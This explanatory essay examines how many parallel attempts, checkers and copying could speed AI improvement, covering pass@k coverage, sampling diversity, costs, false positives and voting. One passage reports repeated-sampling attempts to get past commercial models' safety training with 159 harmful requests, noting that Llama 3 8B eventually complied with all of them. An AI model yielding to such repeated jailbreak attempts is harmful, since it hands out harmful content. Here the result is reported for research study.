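# How rapid trial, error and replication can give AI systems an advantage across tasks

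## The argument and its parts

Trial and error means making attempts at a problem, testing them and keeping what works. People learn this way too, but computers can do it on a much larger scale. A developer can have an artificial intelligence (AI) system make thousands of attempts at a task at once, keep the attempts that pass a test, train the system to produce more like them, and copy the trained system to every machine that runs it. Some researchers and forecasters argue that this combination lets AI systems improve faster than people across a wide range of tasks. The argument rests on separate claims about attempts, tests, training and copying, and it can hold for some tasks but not others.

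### Basic terms

An AI *model* is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its *weights*. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, over many examples, until the program gives better results. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run many copies of the model at once. Each running copy is called an *instance*.

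An *attempt* is one complete try at a task by an AI system, such as an answer, a program, a game or an experiment. A *checker*, which many researchers call a "verifier", is whatever scores the attempt. For a program, the checker may be a suite of tests, and for a mathematical proof, it may be software that verifies every step. For an essay, it may be a human reader or a second model trained to predict what readers prefer. *Reinforcement learning* is training that changes the AI system's weights so that attempts that scored well become more likely.

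Chess shows the pieces working together. In 2021 Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, used it to contrast two ways of getting a computer to do something. The chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people had written, for example that capturing the opponent's queen is worth 9 points. AlphaZero, a later system, began by playing random moves against itself. After each game the training procedure strengthened some connections in its network and weakened others, so that the network linked positions like the ones it had just met more closely with the side that had won. After a very large number of games it could judge who was likely to win from a given position, and so pick good moves. Each game was an attempt, and the rules of chess were the checker, since they settle who has won. (AlphaZero also contained some traditional programming, which Karnofsky leaves aside for simplicity.)

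### The premises

With these terms the argument fits into four premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI system can make many varied attempts at a task cheaply.
2. A checker can tell better attempts from worse ones.
3. Developers, or the system itself, can build on the winning attempts or train on them.
4. Developers can copy the result exactly to any number of instances.
5. Therefore AI improves quickly at every task for which all four premises hold.

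The word "varied" matters because ten thousand identical attempts are worth no more than one. "Cheaply" matters too, and falling computing costs support the argument. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years. They add that more advanced systems may need much more computing power, which would offset part of the saving.

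Trial and error makes cumulative progress only when later trials can build on earlier successes. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, gives the example of a thief who has stolen a bank card but doesn't know its four-digit code. The cash machine checks each code with perfect accuracy, but a wrong code gives no hint about the right one, so the thief can only work through the 10,000 possibilities. If the machine confirmed each correct digit, forty tries would always be enough, ten for each place. Most real problems lie between these two cases. Some partial successes point towards better solutions, while others lead to a dead end, where every small change makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere.

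Cziko points out that copying a program to another computer gives that machine an ability without any trial and error of its own, but creates nothing new. Someone first had to develop the program by finding and removing its bugs. Copying therefore makes an existing improvement more valuable but doesn't produce a new one. It can speed up the search for improvements indirectly, because every copy of a better system can also make attempts.

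### A rate for improvement

A simple formula shows how the parts trade off:

improvements kept per day = attempts per day × chance that an attempt is an improvement × chance that the checker recognises it

In an invented example, a person makes 10 attempts a day at improving a piece of software, each with a 5% chance of being an improvement. An AI system makes 10,000 attempts a day, each with a 0.1% chance. Both have a perfect checker, so the last term is 1. The person finds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 improvements a day, and the system finds 10,000 × 0.001 = 10.

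Each of the system's attempts is fifty times less likely to succeed than the person's, but it makes a thousand times as many, so it finds twenty times as many improvements. This lead would disappear if the system made only 500 attempts a day, or if its checker recognised only one improvement in twenty. A large number of attempts can therefore make up for a low success rate, but only if the checker recognises enough of the improvements.

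The formula counts the improvements that the checker accepts but ignores the bad changes that it accepts by mistake. These mistakes can make a checker that works well for a careful person useless to a system that makes many guesses. Suppose the checker accepts every improvement but also 1% of the other attempts. The person then keeps about one bad change for every five good ones. The system makes 9,990 unsuccessful attempts a day, so it keeps about 100 bad changes along with its 10 good ones, and about ten of every eleven changes it keeps are bad.

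The formula also ignores duplicates. The system's ten finds may all be the same improvement, in which case it has found only one. The formula doesn't measure the size of each improvement either. If each of the system's ten daily improvements makes the software 0.1% faster, the total gain is about 1% a day. A person who finds a 5% improvement every second day averages about 2.5% a day and stays ahead.

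### Where the argument comes from

The core idea is older than computers. In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell gave it its best-known form, "blind variation and selective retention," in which a thinker produces variations without knowing which will work, tests them, and keeps the ones that do. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) lists the writers Campbell drew on, including Henri Poincaré, Ernst Mach and Alexander Bain. Bain was the earliest of them, and his 1855 book came out before Darwin had published his theory.

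In Campbell's principle, as the Principia Cybernetica Web explains it, "blind" means that the process generating candidates has no foreknowledge about them. This is a weaker condition than randomness. Simonton treated the two as the same for years and now counts that among his mistakes. He has since proposed measuring how "sighted" an idea is by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that the thinker comes up with it straight away, how useful it turns out to be, and how far the thinker knew its usefulness beforehand. A standard remedy that an expert recalls at once scores close to 1. An unusual idea (0.1) that works well (0.9) and began as an informed hunch (0.5) scores 0.045. Nobody could have known that this second idea was worth keeping without testing it.

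An AI model's attempts are somewhere in the middle. A model trained on many human-written programs proposes changes similar to those programmers make, which succeed far more often than random edits would. In the rate formula, this raises the chance that an attempt is an improvement.

Campbell called his process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". Cziko, though sympathetic, thinks this goes too far if it means that every mechanism now producing a good fit must work by selection. One of Cziko's exceptions is a locksmith, who can press a blank key into a lock and file it along the marks without guessing. The other is backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which calculates from the network's errors which way to change each weight. Modern reinforcement learning combines selection with calculation. The system generates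 attempts and the checker scores them, as in Campbell's scheme, but calculation then turns the scores into changes to the weights. Bickhard and Campbell later made a milder claim in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, that variation and selection is the form of explanation "most suited to phenomena of fit".

Psychologists have argued for decades over whether human creativity is blind, and many of Campbell's critics hold that knowledge guides creative people. The AI argument doesn't depend on the answer, since it requires only varied attempts and a checker that sorts them. But one part of the dispute also applies to AI. Simonton once proposed an "equal-odds rule", which holds that a creator's ratio of successes to attempts stays the same however many attempts the creator makes. The rate formula assumes something similar when it multiplies any number of attempts by one fixed chance of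 success. Several studies have challenged the rule for people. It may also fail for an AI system working on a single problem, because the easy improvements run out.

Writers on AI added copying to the argument. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) drew on earlier work by Carl Shulman to describe a digital mind that applies trial and error to itself. It makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, each with a different modification, puts them through long tests and deletes those whose modification did harm or nothing. Sotala also described skills as modules that one mind can hand to all the others once it has mastered them. He noted that copying depends on having enough hardware, and that most of the other advantages depend on minds being easy to modify, which he left as an open question.

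Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a similar list of ten advantages, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. Three of them bear directly on the argument. Software is easier to experiment on than brain tissue, faithful copies of it can run on all available hardware, and the copies can pool what they learn. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of a program synchronising their databases, so that each has whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. He noted that this requires a common format for memories, so it would not work between every pair of machine minds.

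Instances of the same model meet that requirement automatically, because their weights correspond number for number. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed out that each instance can therefore work out a small change to the weights from its own experience, and that a central computer can average the changes and apply the result to every instance.

Genewein and colleagues combine these points in a list of six advantages of digital over biological intelligence: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move to other hardware, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of learning experiences. They go beyond Sotala and Bostrom by claiming that all six grow with computing power, widening the gap between people and AI systems. They also warn that a shared record of what another agent did may be insufficient for learning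 to make decisions oneself, because watching an action is different from choosing it and seeing what it causes.

### Evolution, human learning and AI systems

Biological evolution is the oldest example of trial and error with copying. The biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three principles, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* summarises: individuals vary, some variants do better than others in a given environment, and offspring inherit the difference. These principles match the premises about attempts, checking and copying fairly closely. But evolution took a very long time to produce anything complicated, which looks like an objection to the argument.

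Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, works through the reasons with two formulas from population genetics. Let *s* be the advantage of a mutation, so that *s* = 0.03 means that its carriers have on average 1.03 times as many children as others. The chance that the mutation spreads through the population at all is about 2*s*, here 6%. If it does spread, and the population has *N* members, the number of generations it needs is

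2 ln(*N*) / *s*

With *N* = 100,000, this gives 768 generations. For a species with 25 years between generations, one small improvement takes about 19,000 years to spread, and 94 out of 100 such improvements die out before they can. Mechanisms with several parts are even harder to evolve. Suppose a second mutation gives a 5% advantage only to animals that already have the first, and 1% of the population has the first. The second mutation's average advantage is then 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is one in a thousand, so it is unlikely to spread until the first is common.

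People are much better at choosing what to try. Yudkowsky gives the example of a programmer who designs a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because she can plan one part in anticipation of another and learn from a single test. But people pass skills on slowly. Sotala points out that a child needs two to three decades before doing productive work, and that raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. The next child starts again from nothing, and although books and teaching help, a reader has to rebuild the skill from a compressed description of it.

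An AI system can make a number of attempts closer to evolution's and direct them to some extent using what it has learned from human work. Its developers can then distribute an improvement by copying a file, without waiting the 768 generations. This is the best reason to think that evolution's pace is a poor guide to AI's.

Yudkowsky himself drew the opposite conclusion in 2007. He thought a planner who made random changes and waited 768 rounds for a 3% gain would not last long. A reader replied that the method might be worth using if each round of testing took few enough resources. Yudkowsky answered that genetic algorithms, programs that imitate evolution, did well on small designs with clear success criteria but failed on anything larger, because the number of possible combinations grows too quickly. Both have a point, since using fewer resources per test allows more attempts, but for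 a large design the chance that a random change helps can shrink faster than computing power grows. The case for AI is therefore much stronger when a trained model proposes the changes.

### Where the advantage should be largest

If the premises are right, AI's advantage should be largest on tasks where feedback is fast and accurate and takes few resources to produce. Speed matters because a system can't usefully make more attempts in a day than its checker can score, and accuracy matters because as the system makes more attempts, more failed attempts will be mistakenly accepted.

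The cost of each test matters because failed attempts cost money too. In the invented example, the system needs 1,000 tests for each improvement and the person needs 20. At one cent a test, the system's improvement costs only $10. When tests are expensive, choosing better what to try matters more than making many attempts. At $1,000 a test, an improvement costs $1 million for the system and $20,000 for the person.

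Chess meets all three conditions, as does programming with a thorough test suite. Clinical trials check new medicines fairly accurately, but they are slow and expensive. Readers can rate an essay in minutes, but their ratings may reflect how much it pleases them rather than whether it is true. For some work, such as deciding whether a school reform was wise, people don't agree on how to check the answer.

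The four premises are therefore not enough to show that AI will gain an advantage across a wide range of tasks. Either developers must also find good checkers for tasks that now lack them, or skill that a model gains on checkable tasks must carry over to the rest. Karnofsky expected some of both. He imagined training a system to advance science by having a panel of human judges rate its every move, called that wildly impractical, and suggested training AI judges instead, one to assess whether a paper contains original ideas and another to look for errors. He also thought that massive trial and error might give a system general abilities, such as learning from a textbook, which would let it pick up a particular science with far fewer trials. In 2021 he had only preliminary evidence for this. If AI systems improved just as fast on tasks with poor checkers, that would mean either that skill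 carries over very well or that much of the progress comes from something other than trial and error.

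## What many attempts at once can achieve

The argument's first premise is that an AI system can make many varied attempts at a task using few resources. The gain is easiest to calculate with a perfect checker, which accepts every correct attempt and rejects all others. The system then solves a problem if at least one attempt is correct. *Coverage* is the share of problems solved this way, often written as pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts per problem. Real checkers may miss a correct attempt, so coverage is an upper limit on the share of problems a system solves in practice.

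### Coverage of a single problem

Suppose each attempt at a problem has the same chance *p* of being correct, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

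If each attempt has a probability *p* of 1% of being correct, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct one, and 500 have over a 99% chance. For any small *p*, 1/*p* attempts give about a 63% chance, and three times as many give about 95%. The attempts can also run at the same time, so with enough hardware, 500 of them take only as long as the slowest one.

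Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested real models with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt, and solved 7.1% at least once with 10,000. The paper also reports results on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real faults reported in software projects, where the projects' own tests check each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt.

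Some of the gains in such experiments may be luck. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a benchmark of competition math problems, but the checker compared only final answers, and a model can guess a short number correctly by chance.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. On one set of tasks, the small model Tmax-9B reached 84.0% coverage with 32 attempts, compared with 72.8% for a single attempt by the much stronger GLM-5.2. On another set, the two were about level, at 61.8% and 62.3%. When both models had 32 attempts at the first set, GLM-5.2 led by 8 points, down from 17.7 points when each had one attempt.

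### Problems of mixed difficulty

Real collections of problems contain easy and hard ones, which changes how coverage grows. Suppose the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of (1 − *p*)ᵏ over all these values is

share unsolved = 1/(*k* + 1)

Nine attempts then leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every problem instead had *p* = 50%, which gives the same average, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%. The even spread does worse because the easy problems are solved early and the remaining ones are mostly hard. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, for a given average success rate, any spread in difficulty lowers the coverage of repeated attempts.

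Some problems may have *p* = 0, meaning that the model never solves them. If half the problems are like this, coverage never passes 50%, however many attempts the model makes. In an extreme case, Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on competitive programming, and all eight had zero coverage even after 10,000 attempts per problem. The researchers suspect that the models' training data contained too little code.

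In the evenly spread example, the unsolved share falls roughly as *k*⁻¹. This is a *power law*, meaning that one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. Brown and colleagues found that a power law in *k* described the logarithm of coverage reasonably well for most of their models and tasks, though the fit was poor for some, particularly on formal proofs. The power law was puzzling because on any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

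Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) solved the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by examining results separately for 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests, which testers had repeatedly put to commercial models to try to get past their safety training. On each one, the chance that every attempt fails shrank exponentially as attempts increased. The power law appears only in the average, because of the problems whose *p* is close to zero. If the number of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the unsolved share eventually falls as *k*⁻ᵇ, and under mild conditions the reverse also holds. An even spread has *b* = 1, so halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts. With more very hard problems, *b* might be 0.5, and each halving would take four times as many.

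The explanation also accounts for an exception. Llama 3 8B complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of near-impossible cases, and the failure rate fell faster than any power law as attempts increased.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) shows a limit to what repeated attempts can achieve on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems whose answers are hard to guess. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs. A second run added 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 runs to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no run had solved and tried each 100 more times, without success.

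This doesn't prove that *p* was zero. As Epoch AI points out, if a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time, *p* is about one in a thousand, and the model needs about 700 attempts for an even chance of success. Either way, the ceiling is specific to GPT-5, and a better model can have a useful chance of solving problems where GPT-5 had none.

### How much better the best attempt is

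Many tasks have no simple right answer, and attempts at them are better or worse by degrees. Suppose the quality of attempts follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) writes the expected quality of the best of *n* attempts by a language model as the mean plus *E*(*n*) standard deviations. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral, which for the best attempt is

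*E*(*n*) = *n* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Any of the *n* attempts can be the best, φ(*x*) is the probability density at a score of *x*, and Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the chance that all the other attempts score below *x*. The last column below applies the result to a made-up task where attempts average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10.

| Attempts | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
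|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 65 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 99 |

The best of ten attempts scores 15 points higher than a typical single attempt. Going from a thousand attempts to a million adds about the same gain but takes a thousand times as many attempts. When the number of attempts *n* is large, the best score rises only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of *n*, so, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) explains, each further unit of quality requires multiplying the number of attempts.

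Improving the model is often a better use of the money than making more attempts. In the example, if training raises the model's average by one standard deviation, the best of 100 attempts improves by 10 points. The old model would need about 2,600 attempts to achieve the same improvement, and about 180,000 to gain another 10 points. Another way to avoid these diminishing returns is to start a new round of attempts from the best one so far.

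The bell curve is an assumption, and some tasks may not fit it. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) notes that the largest of many draws can follow three different patterns, depending on how quickly the chance of extreme values falls off. If attempts ten times as good are only a hundred times as rare, then making a hundred times as many attempts produces a best attempt about ten times as good. Making many attempts is worth much more on tasks where a few attempts are far better than the rest.

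### Why copies of one model repeat each other

Attempts by copies of the same model are independent in the narrow sense that each uses fresh random numbers and the outcome of one doesn't influence the next. Bay and Yearick checked this using five sessions in which a small Llama model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. Apart from chance variation, each problem's success rate was almost the same in every session, and the remaining correlation was only 0.0007.

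But all the copies have the same weights, so they have the same gaps from training and the same *p* on any given problem. Across the whole set of problems, the correlation between two attempts at the same problem was 0.40, nearly all of it because some problems were harder than others.

Many attempts can solve more problems when the solvers have different abilities. Suppose a solver always solves the same 30% of a set of problems and never solves the rest. Ten copies of it would still solve 30%, while ten solvers that had each learned to solve their own randomly chosen 30% would together solve about 97%.

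Copies also repeat the same mistakes. In the Llama data, the 256 answers to a typical problem amounted to only about 13 different answers, by a measure that gives little weight to rare ones.

Models from different developers also make similar mistakes, so combining them helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading companies' models, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

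The FrontierMath results suggest that different tools add more variety than different developers do. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 165 of the 290 problems had been solved at least once. Of these, 140 had been solved by at least two groups. The other 25 had each been solved by only one group, and ChatGPT Agent solved 14 of them. It was the only system in the comparison that could search the web.

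### Models that become less varied

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, which is called *post-training*. Post-training usually makes each attempt at a task better and can also make attempts more alike.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training and tested them on 15 tasks. The loss of variety in its outputs was in the weights and didn't come from having the model write out its reasoning. The amount lost depended on the training data as well as the method. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), larger base models gave more varied responses than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models' responses were less varied.

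Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt. Training raises that chance to 90% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 54% on average and the base model 5%. From 18 attempts onwards, the base model has higher coverage. With 100 attempts, its coverage is over 99%, while the trained model's can't exceed 60%.

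Real models can behave like this. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) cites earlier experiments with six reinforcement learning methods. The trained models beat their base models when given few attempts but fell behind them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning can expand what a model can do.

The evidence that models repeat themselves in open-ended writing is weaker than it first appeared. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves and one another, even on requests with a vast number of possible answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main measurement, an average similarity of about 0.8 between one model's responses to the same request. They also found that responses expressing different ideas already score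 about 0.7 because they answer the same request. Much of the measured similarity is therefore weak evidence of a shortage of ideas. Still, when they asked each of 15 models for 50 metaphors about time, 80% of the responses compared time to a river. People often use that metaphor too, and nobody has yet collected a reliable set of human answers for comparison.

### Making attempts differ

The simplest remedy is to change the request. When the same researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the responses became more varied on several measures. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify. However, they found no clear increase in the number of distinct ideas, and they didn't test whether the responses were good.

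Another option is to spread out the random numbers used to generate the attempts. A language model's possible responses can be laid out along a line, each taking up a length equal to its probability. Normal sampling picks *k* random points on this line, some of which land close together. *QuasiMoTTo* (Li, Zhan et al., 2026) instead uses *k* evenly spaced points, all shifted by the same random amount. If the correct responses occupied a single stretch covering 1% of the line, 100 evenly spaced points would always hit it, while 100 random points would all miss it 37% of the time.

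In practice the correct responses lie scattered along the line, so the gain is smaller. On four reasoning benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 25% to 47% fewer attempts. Each attempt, taken alone, has the same chance of success as in ordinary sampling, so the method doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also can't help where *p* is zero. Its coverage was often close to the highest that any method can reach while keeping each attempt's chance of success unchanged.

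Going further means changing what the model is likely to produce. The usual way is to raise the *temperature*, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance, but individual attempts get worse at high temperatures. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (Helcig and Jaggi, 2026) instead lets the attempts influence one another. A diffusion language model starts with a blank response and fills it in over many steps, beginning with the positions where it is most confident. Ten attempts run side by side. Before an attempt fills a position, the method lowers each word's score according to how many other attempts have already put that word there. The attempts take turns within each step, so later ones can avoid what earlier ones have just chosen.

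When a model generated each response to school-level word problems as one block, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 2.5 increased the share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts from 63% to 81%, but cut the accuracy of single attempts from 53% to 41%. Using self-repulsion at temperature 0.6 raised both measures, to 87% and 56%.

The benefit was smaller when the model wrote its response in short blocks, which suits it better. Coverage rose from 89.7% to 93.5% on the word problems and from 56.8% to 59.9% on the harder MATH benchmark. Scores for single attempts fell by about two percentage points on both, and from 54.4% to 48.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The method needs no training and no extra runs of the model, but Helcig and Jaggi tested it only on the LLaDA family of diffusion models. They argue that it works less naturally with models that write in a fixed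 order, which can't postpone a disputed word and return to it later.

### What the attempts cost

If checking is free and each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, trying until one succeeds costs *c*/*p* on average. A weaker model is therefore cheaper per solution if its price is lower by a larger factor than its success rate. Suppose a weak model costs 1 cent per attempt and a strong one 20 cents. On an easy problem, where they succeed 20% and 80% of the time, a solution costs 5 cents from the weak model and 25 cents from the strong one. On a hard problem, where they succeed 0.1% and 20% of the time, it costs $10 from the weak model and $1 from the strong one.

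Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts by a weaker model can solve more problems than fewer attempts by a stronger one, depending on the task. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per fault by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total. A single attempt per fault solved 24.0% for $39 with GPT-4o and 26.7% for $51 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a fixed amount of computing, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 also solved more mathematics problems in at least one attempt than the 70-billion-parameter version did. But on competitive programming, the larger version almost always solved more with the same amount of computing.

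*The Retry Tax* (2026) distinguishes the average cost of a solution from the cost of one more, which can be much higher. Suppose each attempt at the evenly spread problems from earlier costs $1, and work on each problem stops once it is solved. The first attempt succeeds on half the problems, but the hundredth succeeds on only one in 101 of those still unsolved, so each new solution at that point costs $101. The average cost per solution over all 100 rounds is only about $5.20. A developer who watches the average may keep paying for attempts long after a stronger model would have been cheaper.

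Parallel attempts can cost less than a single attempt, because the rest can be cancelled after a quick success. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, gives an example in which an attempt has an 80% chance of finding a proof for $1 and a 10% chance of finding one for $100. Counting only runs that end in a proof, one attempt costs $12 on average. Two parallel attempts, both stopped at the first proof, together cost $8 on average, because they rarely both miss the $1 proof.

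More attempts aren't always the best use of a budget, though. On one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, ten parallel attempts found a proof 87.5% of the time for $483. Six attempts, with more money spent on each, succeeded 94.2% of the time for $535.

All these sums depend on being able to discard failed attempts. That is possible with a failed proof, but not when an AI agent has already changed a customer's records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, while GPT-6 Astra came eighth. When total spending was instead divided by the number of tasks a model completed in all 20 runs, GPT-5.4 had the lowest cost at $6.80 per task, followed by Astra at $7.45 and then GPT-5.6 Sol.

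## Telling good attempts from bad

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. To use the answer, someone also has to identify the correct attempt, and an imperfect checker can discard it and keep a wrong one. *Selection accuracy*, the share of problems for which the chosen attempt is correct, is often far lower than coverage.

### Kinds of checker

The table lists common checkers, roughly from the most reliable to the least.

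| Checker | What a good result means | How a bad attempt can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | Every step of a formal proof follows from the rules | The formal statement differs from what the mathematician meant |
| Game result | The player won under the rules | The opponent was weak, or the player was lucky |
| Test suite | The program works on the tested inputs | The program fails on inputs that nobody tested |
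| Learned scoring model | The attempt resembles work that earned high ratings | The attempt looks like good work but contains a mistake |
| Majority vote | The model gives this answer more often than any other | The model keeps making the same mistake |
| Human judgement | A person finds the attempt convincing | The person misses an error or likes the style |

The most reliable checkers apply to relatively few tasks. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proof assistant Lean can't process every mathematical proof, and that human judgement is expensive, noisy and hard to scale.

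The order in the lower half of the table depends on the task. A specialist who reads a proof line by line is more reliable than a vote among copies of one model. Votes and learned scores can be about equally good. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a model make 100 attempts at each question in four sets covering mathematics, science and general academic topics. On average, a majority vote chose a correct answer 72.2% of the time, and a leading scoring model 72.7%.

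### How false positives limit selection

A *false positive* is a wrong attempt that passes the checker. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts at a problem are correct, and the checker passes every correct attempt and 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 are correct, and all of them pass. Of the 9,900 wrong attempts, 198 are false positives. So 100 of the 298 passing attempts are correct, or about a third. A million attempts would produce a hundred times as many correct attempts and a hundred times as many false positives, so the share would stay the same.

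Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this situation. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *t* the share of correct attempts that pass and *f* the share of wrong attempts that pass. The share of all attempts that pass is then *q* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). If a system makes *k* attempts and submits one of the passing attempts at random, then

chance that the submitted attempt is correct = (*tp*/*q*) × [1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ]

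The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as *k* grows. The ratio *tp*/*q* is the share of passing attempts that are correct. It doesn't depend on *k*, so it sets a limit that more attempts can't raise.

| Attempts | Coverage | Chance that the submitted attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 34% |

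With ten attempts, the imperfect checker does nearly as well as a perfect one, because it usually hasn't accepted a wrong answer yet. With a thousand attempts, the model has almost certainly found the right answer, but the system submits a wrong one two-thirds of the time.

A better checker or a better model would raise the limit. If the checker passed only 0.2% of wrong attempts, 83% of the passing attempts would be correct. If instead the model were right 10% of the time and used the original checker, 85% of the passing attempts would be correct. Rejecting correct attempts does less harm than passing wrong ones. A checker that passed half the correct attempts and no wrong ones would roughly double the number of attempts needed, but every attempt that passed would be correct.

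The checker in this example looks excellent by a common measure, Youden's index, which is *t* − *f*. Its score is 0.98, and a perfect checker's is 1. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, show why that isn't enough. They analyse a system that keeps trying until an attempt passes, which takes about 34 attempts on average in this example. In the simplest case, its shortfall from perfect accuracy is

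(1 − *p*) × (1 − *J* × *p*/*q*)

where *J* is Youden's index. When correct attempts are rare, *p*/*q* is small, and even a value of *J* close to 1 leaves a large shortfall. The hardest problems, where many attempts would be most useful, therefore need the most accurate checkers.

As Iyengar recounts, Stroebl and colleagues showed in 2024 that false positives in test suites limit what language models can achieve through repeated attempts, and that the best number of attempts is often small. They also found that more accurate models had higher false-positive rates on two sets of programming problems.

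Iyengar repeated that comparison for 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The original tests served as the checker, and a much larger set of tests determined which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those by the much stronger GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's wrong programs are nearly right and fail only on unusual inputs. GPT-4o also writes fewer wrong programs, so its passing programs aren't necessarily less trustworthy. But a developer who has measured a checker's error rates on one model can't assume they hold for another.

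Learned scoring models are easier to correct in this respect. With 16 of the 19 scoring models Iyengar examined, a stronger model's wrong answers cleared a fixed pass mark more often than a weaker model's did. When the pass mark was reset for each answering model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this happened with only nine, which is what chance would produce.

### Why votes stop improving

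Many tasks have neither a proof assistant nor a test suite, so developers often choose the most common answer. This works well when a model's mistakes are spread across many answers. If 30% of attempts give the correct answer and ten wrong answers get 7% each, the most common answer among 100 attempts is almost always right.

Now suppose 30% of attempts at a problem give the correct answer but 50% give the same wrong one. Going from a single attempt to a vote among 100 raises coverage from 30% to almost 100%, but lowers the chance that the final answer is right from 30% to about 1%.

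Bay and Yearick prove that, as attempts are added, a vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. In the Llama data on mathematics problems, a single attempt was right about 27% of the time. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose to 88% over 256 attempts, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems. In over half of the vote's successes, then, the correct answer won without a majority, which was possible because the mistakes were scattered across different wrong answers.

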